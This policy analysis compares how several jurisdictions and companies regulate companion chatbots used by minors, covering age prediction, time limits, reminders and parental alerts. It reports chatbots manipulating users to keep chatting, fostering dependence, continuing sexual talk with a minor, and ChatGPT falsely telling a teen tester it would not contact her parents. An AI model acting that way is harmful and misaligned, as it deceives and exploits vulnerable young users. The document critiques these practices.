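Australia may add a general duty of care. In 2024 the government promised to make digital platforms take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and in September 2026 it published a draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*. The draft is unfinished, with one outline marked "to be drafted". It would let the Commissioner order the removal of apps designed mainly to generate fake nudes. How much it helps teenagers who use companion chatbots will depend on whether the final duty covers those private conversations.

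### Britain's gap for one-to-one chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes general duties of care. Companies must assess the risks their services pose and take proportionate steps to reduce them, with stronger protections for children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Parliament wrote the Act for social media and search engines, and Ofcom applies it to chatbots only where they fit the Act's categories.

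According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users share content with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to users one to one and does none of these things.

Character.AI users publish characters for other people to talk to, so the service falls within the Act. A companion that a single user creates and keeps private may fall outside it, even if both apps run on the same model and the conversations are identical. Sexual conversation doesn't necessarily bring a private companion within the Act, because the rules for pornography providers exclude plain text. The Act's coverage is weakest for private, continuous relationships, which parents are least likely to notice.

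UK ministers promised to act after a scandal over sexualised images that people had created with a tool in Grok, X's chatbot. Ofcom had acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers over the tool, according to Stephenson Harwood. On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties, Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. It planned to do this by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, and it also consulted on children's online safety until 26 May.

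The proposed amendment would "allow the government to require" protections from chatbots outside the Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*. Such a power puts no duty on a company until ministers use it. A duty about illegal content would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but it would also miss much of what worries the families in the American lawsuits, such as a chatbot telling a lonely boy that it is wise not to open up to his mother.

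Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive. The need for tailored rules is hard to dispute, because the Act's main duties assume that one user posts something and another sees it, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the reply. Covering products that millions of people use seems worth the added complexity, though a short general duty for all chatbots would be simpler than another set of categories.

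### What European Union law already prohibits

The EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions as of May 2026, according to a paper for the European Parliament's research service (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). Several broader laws may still apply, most importantly the AI Act.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

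Of the two rules, the one on exploiting age is more promising for protecting teenagers. It applies if a system has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that the company intended it. Significant harm is harder to establish. When De Freitas and colleagues tested chatbot replies to a goodbye, the most effective one kept adults chatting for less than a minute and a half longer, which is not a significant harm by itself. A regulator would have to show what hundreds of such replies do to a child over months, and almost no research on adolescents has measured that.

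Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty would help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed a Meta chatbot was a real woman, but it would have done less for Adam Raine, who had started using ChatGPT for homework.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty in July 2025. The duty applies to services that spread users' content to the public, so a private chatbot can fall outside it, much as it falls outside Britain's Act.

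### Italy's fine against Replika

Italy used privacy law to act earlier than any of these regimes. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

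The Garante found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors, but at the time of the 2023 order it had no way to check users' ages, either at registration or later. The Garante also found the age checks Luka later introduced deficient, and it opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka could challenge the fine in an Italian court.

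Like the American states suing over children's data, the Garante didn't have to prove that the chatbot had harmed anyone. But privacy law lets a company correct its paperwork and age checks without changing how the chatbot behaves towards its remaining users.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that deals with that behaviour directly. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is best known for setting 15 as the age at which children could open their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access, so it would probably apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika.

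*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the main duties. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Social networks, video platforms and games couldn't switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Snapchat would probably have to redesign its My AI chatbot.

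Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is narrower than her statement because, as Roeingh points out, it targets the ways companionship can turn into dependency and doesn't ban companionship or emotional engagement, so a child could still confide in a chatbot and come back the next day.

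It is hard to tell when an attachment has become a dependency. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot that seems upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Those signs are fairly easy to test for. But a chatbot can also feel like a friend because it is always kind and always agrees. Roeingh notes that this can result from training, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address. A company might remove all the phrases that show these warning signs and still train its model on whether users come back.

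Companies would have to assess these risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises, which make many of the companion apps, would be exempt from the monitoring. That exemption is a mistake if dependency takes months to develop. Testing before release can catch a chatbot that pleads with users to stay, but only monitoring can reveal that a fifteen-year-old has gradually stopped seeing her friends.

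Accounts differ on who would have to comply. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes the safety-by-design duties as applying to "very large online platforms", an EU category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc. Roeingh describes no such limit for chatbots. Roeingh's reading is more plausible for Article 14, because its exemption for small enterprises would hardly be needed if it applied only to the largest platforms. The stricter enforcement provisions that LaCasse describes, including compliance plans and independent audits, may still apply only to very large platforms.

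The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the proposal reverses the burden of proof, so that platforms must show they are safe. This could matter more than any individual prohibition, because there is so little evidence on whether chatbots cause dependency in adolescents that whoever has to prove the point will probably struggle. The burden now usually falls on the regulator or the family. The proposal would shift it to the company, which has the data and can run the trials. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

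The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the text of the KIDS Act. Members of the Parliament have already supported stricter rules. In 2025 its consumer protection committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, unless parents consent, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The vote was not binding. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe objects that the KIDS Act would duplicate existing laws.

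### Addictive design and the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published a second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would update consumer law for users of all ages. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any business from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The equivalent rule in the Digital Services Act is limited to online platforms, but this one would also cover a private companion app. It also wouldn't require significant harm, which makes it a better fit than the AI Act for a chatbot that pleads with users not to leave. A company could still argue that a sentence written by a model isn't part of the interface.

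The proposal addresses addictive design partly by letting users disable features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the Act leaves too much responsibility with users. This objection is especially strong for companion chatbots, because a teenager who is attached to a character is unlikely to change the settings to make it less engaging. Under California's law, by contrast, limits are on by default and stay on until a parent changes them.

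The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. If European law treats lost time as a harm in itself, regulators could act against designs that prolong use well before anyone is seriously hurt.

Other provisions affect how companion apps earn money from children. Businesses couldn't use profiling to target advertising at anyone they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. In products aimed at minors or known to be used by them, virtual currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them. But businesses wouldn't have to collect extra data to identify minors for advertising purposes, so the proposal's protection depends on age checks under the KIDS Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer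 Protection*, credit the proposal with many valuable ideas but question its scope and coherence. Lawmakers have only just received the proposal, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China has gone furthest in regulating the relationship between users and chatbots. It published draft measures on "anthropomorphic interactive AI" at the end of December 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe them as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, which initially focused on controlling online content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

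China's measures cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users, according to *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by Macau Post Daily. These services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* adds that the final measures set specific requirements on emotional dependency, minors and addiction, and supplement China's existing AI rules.

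Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the December draft required services to make leaving easy and to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The wording that took effect in July may differ.

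Human takeover would address the failure with the strongest evidence in the documented cases, the lack of any handover to human help. It would also take a lot of staff time. If 0.15% of an app's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, an app with a million weekly users would have 1,500 people to help. At half an hour each, that is 750 hours of work a week, or about 20 full-time staff, not counting false alarms or night shifts. A large company could afford this but would have to find people trained for the work.

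Privacy suffers more in China than elsewhere. A company can hand over a conversation only if it monitors what users write, and Chinese companies must also police political speech for the government. A teenager there has good reason to wonder who else might read the conversation. A democracy could copy the handover without the censorship, but it would need strict limits on what reviewers could see and keep.

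### Brazil's law on children online

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026, applies to digital products and services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. This scope is broad enough to include most popular chatbots, whether or not they search the web or let users share content, so the law doesn't need a definition of a companion chatbot.

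Brazilian law combines a general duty with some fixed rules. Companies must take reasonable measures, starting at the design stage, against risks that include the encouragement of self-harm and suicide. Default settings must also limit features that artificially prolong use, such as notifications and rewards for time spent. The national data protection authority enforces the law and can fine companies up to 50 million reais per violation. Legislators mainly had social media and games in mind, so how much the law helps chatbot users will depend on whether the authority treats a persona or a message urging the user to stay as a feature that prolongs use.

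### General duties and fixed rules

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Design or content | Limit on duration | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Age-Restricted Material Codes (in force) | Companion chatbots and other services that can produce restricted material | Mainly content | None | eSafety Commissioner |
| Britain, Online Safety Act (in force) | Chatbots that are part of user-to-user, search or pornography services | Both, but mainly content | None | Ofcom |
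| EU, AI Act (Articles 5 and 50 in force) | AI systems generally | Design | None | National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission |
| EU, KIDS Act (proposed) | Companions and general chatbots open to minors | Mainly design | One hour a day on restricted social media accounts for ages 13–14 | Commission, at least for the largest platforms |
| EU, Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Businesses dealing with consumers | Mainly design | None, but users could disable addictive features | National authorities and the Commission |
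| Italy, GDPR (in force) | Companies that process personal data | Use of data | None | Garante |
| China, measures on human-like AI (in force) | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | Both | Break prompt after two hours in the draft | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| Brazil, Digital Statute (in force) | Services aimed at minors or likely to be used by them | Both | No fixed limit | Data protection authority |

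Britain and Brazil impose general duties to reduce risk. Australia's codes and the AI Act's disclosure rule are closer to fixed rules, since they tell a company fairly precisely what it has to do. The AI Act's ban on exploiting age is broadly worded, but it prohibits only serious abuses and doesn't impose a general duty of care. The KIDS Act would add a broad duty to avoid creating dependency, along with fixed rules on memory and on where chatbots appear. China also combines broad duties with fixed rules.

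A general duty of care does little to protect minors if the law doesn't cover the chatbot they use. Britain's duties don't apply if the suicidal 15-year-old in the earlier hypothetical uses a private companion chatbot that doesn't search the web or produce pornography. Australia's codes require crisis information, which his chatbot has already given him. China's draft would have required a prompt to take a break two hours into his four-hour session and, once he had explicitly mentioned suicide, a person to join the conversation.

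## Do age checks, time limits and parental alerts work?

Lawsuits and regulators pushed the largest chatbot companies to restrict minors' use before most of these laws took effect. Testers have since found that switching a feature off usually works if the company knows the user is a minor. Age prediction, reminders and alerts have worked less well because each depends on software detecting something about the user.

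### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduces parental controls |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta | Announces parental controls over AI characters |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI | Announces the rollout of age prediction |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta | Announces a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters |
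| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI | Adds parental alerts about eating disorders |

Character.AI made the most drastic change, which it announced on 29 October, giving teenagers less than four weeks' notice (Nolan, 2025). Australia's eSafety Commissioner also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

Meta first planned to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block specific characters and see which topics came up. Three months later, Meta decided to pause teenagers' access to the characters altogether until a new version was ready, according to the updated version of its post *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). The pause covers anyone who gave a teenage birthday and anyone Meta's software suspects of being a teenager. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

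OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but changed the product for them. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, according to *Friend or Tool?* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised break reminders, more alerts for parents, and replies that avoid romantic language and do not encourage emotional dependence.

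Reporters have tested some of the simpler age blocks. Before Character.AI's ban, Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could not open certain popular characters, while an adult account could. 404 Media found that accounts with a minor's birthdate got an error page when opening Meta's AI Studio, where users make their own characters. All of these accounts had declared a minor's age, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a study of young Character.AI users, notes that it was easy to sign up with a false one.

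Rules about how a chatbot talks are harder to enforce than a block. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. But when a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch. It also agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned that sleep is important.

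### How age prediction sorts users

OpenAI's age prediction model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, including the age of the account, the hours when someone is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person discusses. An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager can leave the teenage version by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

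Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its software detects 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

A third of the people in the teenage version would be adults, even though the software correctly classifies 95% of adults. The company could catch more minors by lowering the score at which it treats someone as a teenager. If that raised the share of minors detected to 97% and the adult error rate to 15%, it would protect 7,000 more minors and restrict 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor.

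The only real error rate to emerge covers minors mistaken for adults, not adults mistaken for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at times took about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, the system in the example would miss 12,000 minors instead of 10,000. The same report says ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, of whom it would miss about 12 million. The figure dates from before March 2026, and the system may have improved since.

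OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT's age check mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version, but complaints can't show how common the mistake is. A 5% error rate, for example, would affect about 45 million of the roughly 900 million adults who use ChatGPT each week.

An average also doesn't show which teenagers the software mistakes for adults. A 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework every afternoon gives it plenty of evidence of their age, but a 17-year-old who has stopped doing homework and talks about despair in the middle of the night probably looks more like an adult, and may need the protections more. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the software's errors follow this pattern.

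Age estimates from selfies are also imprecise. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age estimation software in 2024, the best program was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of photographs. Software that accurate can tell a 13-year-old from a 30-year-old but will often confuse a 17-year-old with a 19-year-old, so some services ask for a document from anyone who looks under 25.

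### When users say how old they are

Children often mention their age in conversation. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested what five popular chatbots did with such information. They ran 1,050 short conversations, most of them written in the style and spelling of children aged 5 to 11, and then asked each chatbot to guess the user's age. When the child had stated an age, birthday or school grade, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time. With only indirect clues, such as a favourite cartoon, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on.

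None of the five chatbots blocked a child, although all five companies prohibited children under 13 from using them without a parent's involvement. Some replies contained emojis and childish slang even as they stated that the user was not a child. Figueira and colleagues argue that when a user states their age, the company has "actual knowledge" of it under the federal children's privacy law. If courts agree, the states suing OpenAI over children's data will find it easier to prove what the company knew.

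The test ran in December 2025 and January 2026, around the time OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction, and the conversations averaged fewer than five exchanges. The Youth AI Safety Institute later gave ChatGPT many more clues about the user's age. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some prompts stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

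OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its system deliberately waits for several signals, which can take up to two weeks, and gives users some extra protection in the meantime, so seven days may have been too short. Waiting for more than a single sentence is reasonable because adults joke, and a father may type a question in his daughter's words. But two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis, and wrongly restricting an adult does little harm if the restriction is easy to reverse. The company could apply the full protections as soon as someone claims to be 13 and lift them if other signals suggest the user is an adult.

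### Privacy and free expression

A strict age check makes adults prove who they are before they can ask a private question. People ask chatbots about abortions, debts and violent husbands, and some will stop if they have to show a passport. Others have no valid ID. OpenAI called its plan, which might require ID, "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

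Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users, which the vendor had used to review appeals about age. Persona deletes OpenAI users' selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them, so the risk is lower but still exists.

With age prediction, most adults don't have to show an identity document. In the worked example, 855,000 of the 900,000 adults would never have to prove their age. But the software examines everyone's topics and habits, including those of people who would have preferred to show a card once. A reusable age token, which Figueira and colleagues describe, would partly avoid both problems. The user proves her age on her own device, and each app learns only that she is, for example, over 18.

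Minors have rights here as well. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because a state can't restrict ideas just because it thinks children shouldn't hear them. The court took a different view of pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law that requires adult websites to check ages. A chatbot that explains chemistry and contraception has much more in common with a library than with a pornography site, so a law that excluded minors from it would face a serious challenge. (The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a company may exclude whomever it likes.)

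These objections are strongest against bans. A 15-year-old using ChatGPT's teenage version can still ask about evolution, her period or her parents' divorce. If an age check only stops a chatbot from flirting with her or keeping a conversation going all night, it restricts little that free expression is meant to protect.

### Time limits and the evidence from gaming

No published study has measured whether time limits on chatbots help teenagers. The closest evidence comes from video games. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and banned them from playing late at night. David Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play for their 2023 paper, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They found that after the rule took effect, an account was about 14% more likely to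 be played heavily in any given week.

Zendle and colleagues could not see players' ages, so a rise in play among adults could have hidden a drop among minors. The study gives good reason to doubt that the rule made a large difference to heavy gaming overall, but it can't rule out a benefit for children.

In 2021, China tightened its limit on minors' online gaming to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, then reported that minors' share of the time spent on its domestic games had fallen from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. The company counted only accounts it knew belonged to minors, so if a boy had switched to his grandmother's account, the figures would have shown a drop in minors' playing time.

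South Korea took a narrower approach from 2011, when it barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and six in the morning. Jiyun Choi and colleagues (2018) used national surveys of adolescents and found that internet use fell a little at first but later rose again. They found no meaningful lasting effect on internet addiction or sleep. Most mobile games were exempt, and teenagers were moving to phones anyway. The ban ended in January 2022.

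Chatbot limits will probably be easier to evade than China's limits on gaming. Chinese players had to register under their real names, whereas a teenager elsewhere can often open a second account or switch to another company's chatbot. But a teenager who has spent months talking to one character may not want a substitute, while one puzzle game can easily replace another. A limit might therefore reduce chatbot use more than it would reduce gaming, and upset users more.

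A limit could also help without reducing total use, because long conversations are riskier for reasons that don't apply to games. In the earlier illustration, each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. At Adam Raine's alleged rate of messages, a two-hour cap would cut his daily replies from about 325 to about 176, and the daily chance of at least one harmful reply from 80% to 59%. Over three days at the capped rate, the chance would be 93%. A cap slows how quickly the risk builds up but can't make an unreliable chatbot safe. It would help more if each break also cleared the earlier messages that had been weakening the safeguards.

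Existing controls vary in how hard they are to bypass. Meta lets parents limit use of a whole app, including its AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours shut the app down during times a parent chooses. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers couldn't bypass Quiet Hours within ChatGPT, but they could by changing the time zone on their phone. OpenAI could easily fix this by using the clock on its own servers.

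### Break reminders

Reminders leave the teenager to decide whether to stop, and ChatGPT seldom gives them. The institute's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts to the new teenage version and saw two reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts across several chats over three hours saw none. ChatGPT seems to track the length of each conversation, so a teenager who starts a new chat every half hour could go all evening without a reminder.

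Even frequent reminders might barely reduce use. TikTok introduced a default prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use, which they could dismiss by entering a passcode. In the company's own tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported in 2024. TikTok objected that the published extracts were misleading.

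Research on gambling is only slightly more encouraging. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a pop-up that appeared on an online slot machine after 1,000 consecutive games. About nine times as many players stopped at that point after the pop-up was introduced, but they were only about 1% of those who saw it.

TikTok's reminder reduced use by about 90 seconds a day. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a single reply to a goodbye that hinted at "one more thing" kept adults chatting for 82 seconds longer. The studies involve different products and people, but the effects are similar in size, which suggests that one such reply from a chatbot could undo the benefit of a reminder. California's time limits don't depend on a teenager's willpower, because only a parent can lift them.

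### Parental alerts

Parental alerts address the most consistent failure in the documented cases, where nobody who could help knew what the teenager was writing. If parents have linked their account to their child's, OpenAI can notify them by email, text or push notification after its systems detect a serious risk. The notice names the kind of concern but doesn't include the conversation.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. Testers played four teenagers in crisis for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. In separate tests over several weeks, two older accounts produced four alerts. Two came before the August launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the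 launch arrived within an hour.

OpenAI replied that most of these tests may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer, but did not publish how many. It concluded that alerts depend on weeks of alarming history rather than on how serious a message is. The linking delay could explain much of this pattern, because the older accounts had also been linked for longer.

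OpenAI's objection does not apply to the three-day delay, which happened on an account that had been active for weeks. Parents could hardly have planned for the three-hour wait, because OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after the institute's review. The institute takes money from technology companies, including OpenAI, so a bias against the company would be surprising. When the institute tested mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

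Faster alerts would bring more false alarms. Suppose one million teenagers have linked accounts, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for users of all ages. If the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will send 1,350 justified alerts and about 5,000 mistaken ones that week. If the mistakes were random, 23% of families whose child was never in danger would get at least one false alert within a year (1 − 0.995^52). In practice, the software would repeatedly flag the same teenagers, such as those who write bleak poetry, and their parents may start to ignore the alerts after several false alarms.

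Human review can remove many of these errors, but only if there are enough reviewers. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the child safety advocate Josh Golin asks how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long each review takes. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether slow alerts reflect careful review or a shortage of staff.

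A teenager who knows that a chatbot may report her might also stop confiding in it. In a 2002 study by Diane Reddy and colleagues, 59% of girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin said they would stop or delay using some or all sexual health services if the clinic had to tell their parents they wanted contraception. They were predicting their own behavior, and teenagers may respond differently to alerts about suicide. But in RAND's survey, most young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody, and for some of them the chatbot may be the only place a warning sign appears.

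ChatGPT can make the loss of trust worse. One of the institute's testers had an account with alerts switched on, and ChatGPT told her that it would not contact her parents. A teenager who relied on that promise and then learned that her parents had been alerted would have good reason never to disclose anything again. Explaining the alerts honestly at the outset would deter some teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, but it would avoid deceiving them.

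Parental alerts are most dangerous when the parent is the cause of the distress. One of the teenagers the testers played, 14-year-old Amara, wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. For a child like her, alerting her father could be worse than alerting no one. California's law allows an exception when notifying a parent would risk serious harm, but the software has to detect the abuse first. It would be safer to let teenagers name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and to put them in touch with a trained person when they have no safe adult to tell.

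The case for alerting parents is strong when a teenager describes an imminent suicide attempt and has no known danger at home, because a missed warning could mean a death, which is worse than the awful conversation a false alarm may cause. The case is much weaker for sadness or a vague reference to dying, where a chatbot can encourage the teenager to talk to someone without alerting her parents. Schools face the same choice with software that monitors pupils' computers. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND reported in 2023 that school staff credited such software with identifying pupils at risk of suicide, but that hardly any research had tested its accuracy or its effect on pupils.

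Parental alerts may never cover most teenagers, because few parents use such controls. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. OpenAI has not published a figure. If it were as low as Snapchat's, even perfect alerts would reach the parents of only one teenage user in 50.

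Parents also can't supervise an app they don't know about. *What Parents Can See*, a study of Reddit posts, found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did, although both groups mentioned general assistants about equally. Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can avoid supervision by opening another account with a different email address or using ChatGPT without logging in.

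### Losing a companion suddenly

Some teenagers were badly upset when Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for users under 18. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes Olga Lopez, then 13, who said she was losing the memories she had with her chatbots. Another teenager wrote about crying for days. A third used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

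*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* examined accounts from users who had come to use companion chatbots to help them cope. When age restrictions were imposed, they felt they had lost that support, and they asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. One user recommended sensible limits for younger users and measures to prevent sexual material. Another described a character that kept using sexual language after learning the user was underage.

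Adults have reacted similarly. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users' posts became more negative and that many seemed to be mourning a partner whose identity had changed. *Disrupted Companionship* classes the ban on under-18s with other changes that reduce how much or how long people can use a companion, such as Chai's decision to show only 14 days of chat history.

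Nobody knows how many teenagers the ban hurt, or for how long. No study has compared teenagers' mental health before and after it, and the people who post about a loss are the ones who felt it most. Their grief also doesn't show that the ban was wrong, because people can feel terrible after giving up something harmful, such as cigarettes, as well as after losing something good, such as a friend.

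The distress is a reason not to remove access abruptly. The suicide attempt by "Nina" after she lost access is one case and can't show how often this happens, but it should make a company cautious about cutting off all its young users within a month. Character.AI could have closed registration to new minors at once, reduced existing users' time over several months, let them keep copies of their chats, and contacted those whose conversations already showed a risk of suicide. The wind-down could not have been very long, because children would have kept using a product the company considered unsafe for them.

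### Restricting minors or changing the product for everyone

Age checks rest on the assumption that the product is acceptable for adults. When Character.AI announced its ban, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the ban addressed the broader harms of chatbots. An age check would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died, or Thongbue Wongbandue, an adult with a cognitive impairment.

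The alternative is to stop optimising chatbots for engagement, whoever is using them. A company would no longer train its models on whether users keep talking, choose between versions by how often people return, or let characters plead with users who try to leave. This would not require checking identity documents or predicting ages, so it would also protect a 17-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult.

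Suppose an age check detects a share *d* of all minors, and a restriction prevents a share *r* of the harm to those it detects. If harm is spread evenly among minors, the restriction prevents *d* × *r* of the total. If the check misses 12% of minors, *d* is 0.88, so a restriction that prevented half the harm to the minors it reached would prevent 44% overall. A change applied to all users would protect minors equally well if it prevented 44% of the harm to them, and any benefit to adults would be additional. Where teenagers can easily claim to be adults, *d* is lower, so a change for all users would need to prevent less harm to match the restriction.

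No one knows whether removing engagement optimisation would prevent 44% of the harm or 4%. It would do nothing about sexual content, and it might not remove sycophancy, which has other causes. Adults may also want a companion that is hard to leave, much as they want gripping novels. A company that can't measure what keeps people interested will find it harder to make a good companion.

Enforcement is also difficult, because a product can be more engaging simply by being better. But the worst practices leave records. Chai labelled replies by whether the user sent another message, and Meta tested versions for how much they increased use. An auditor with access to a company's training data and launch decisions could look for targets like these without judging any conversation.

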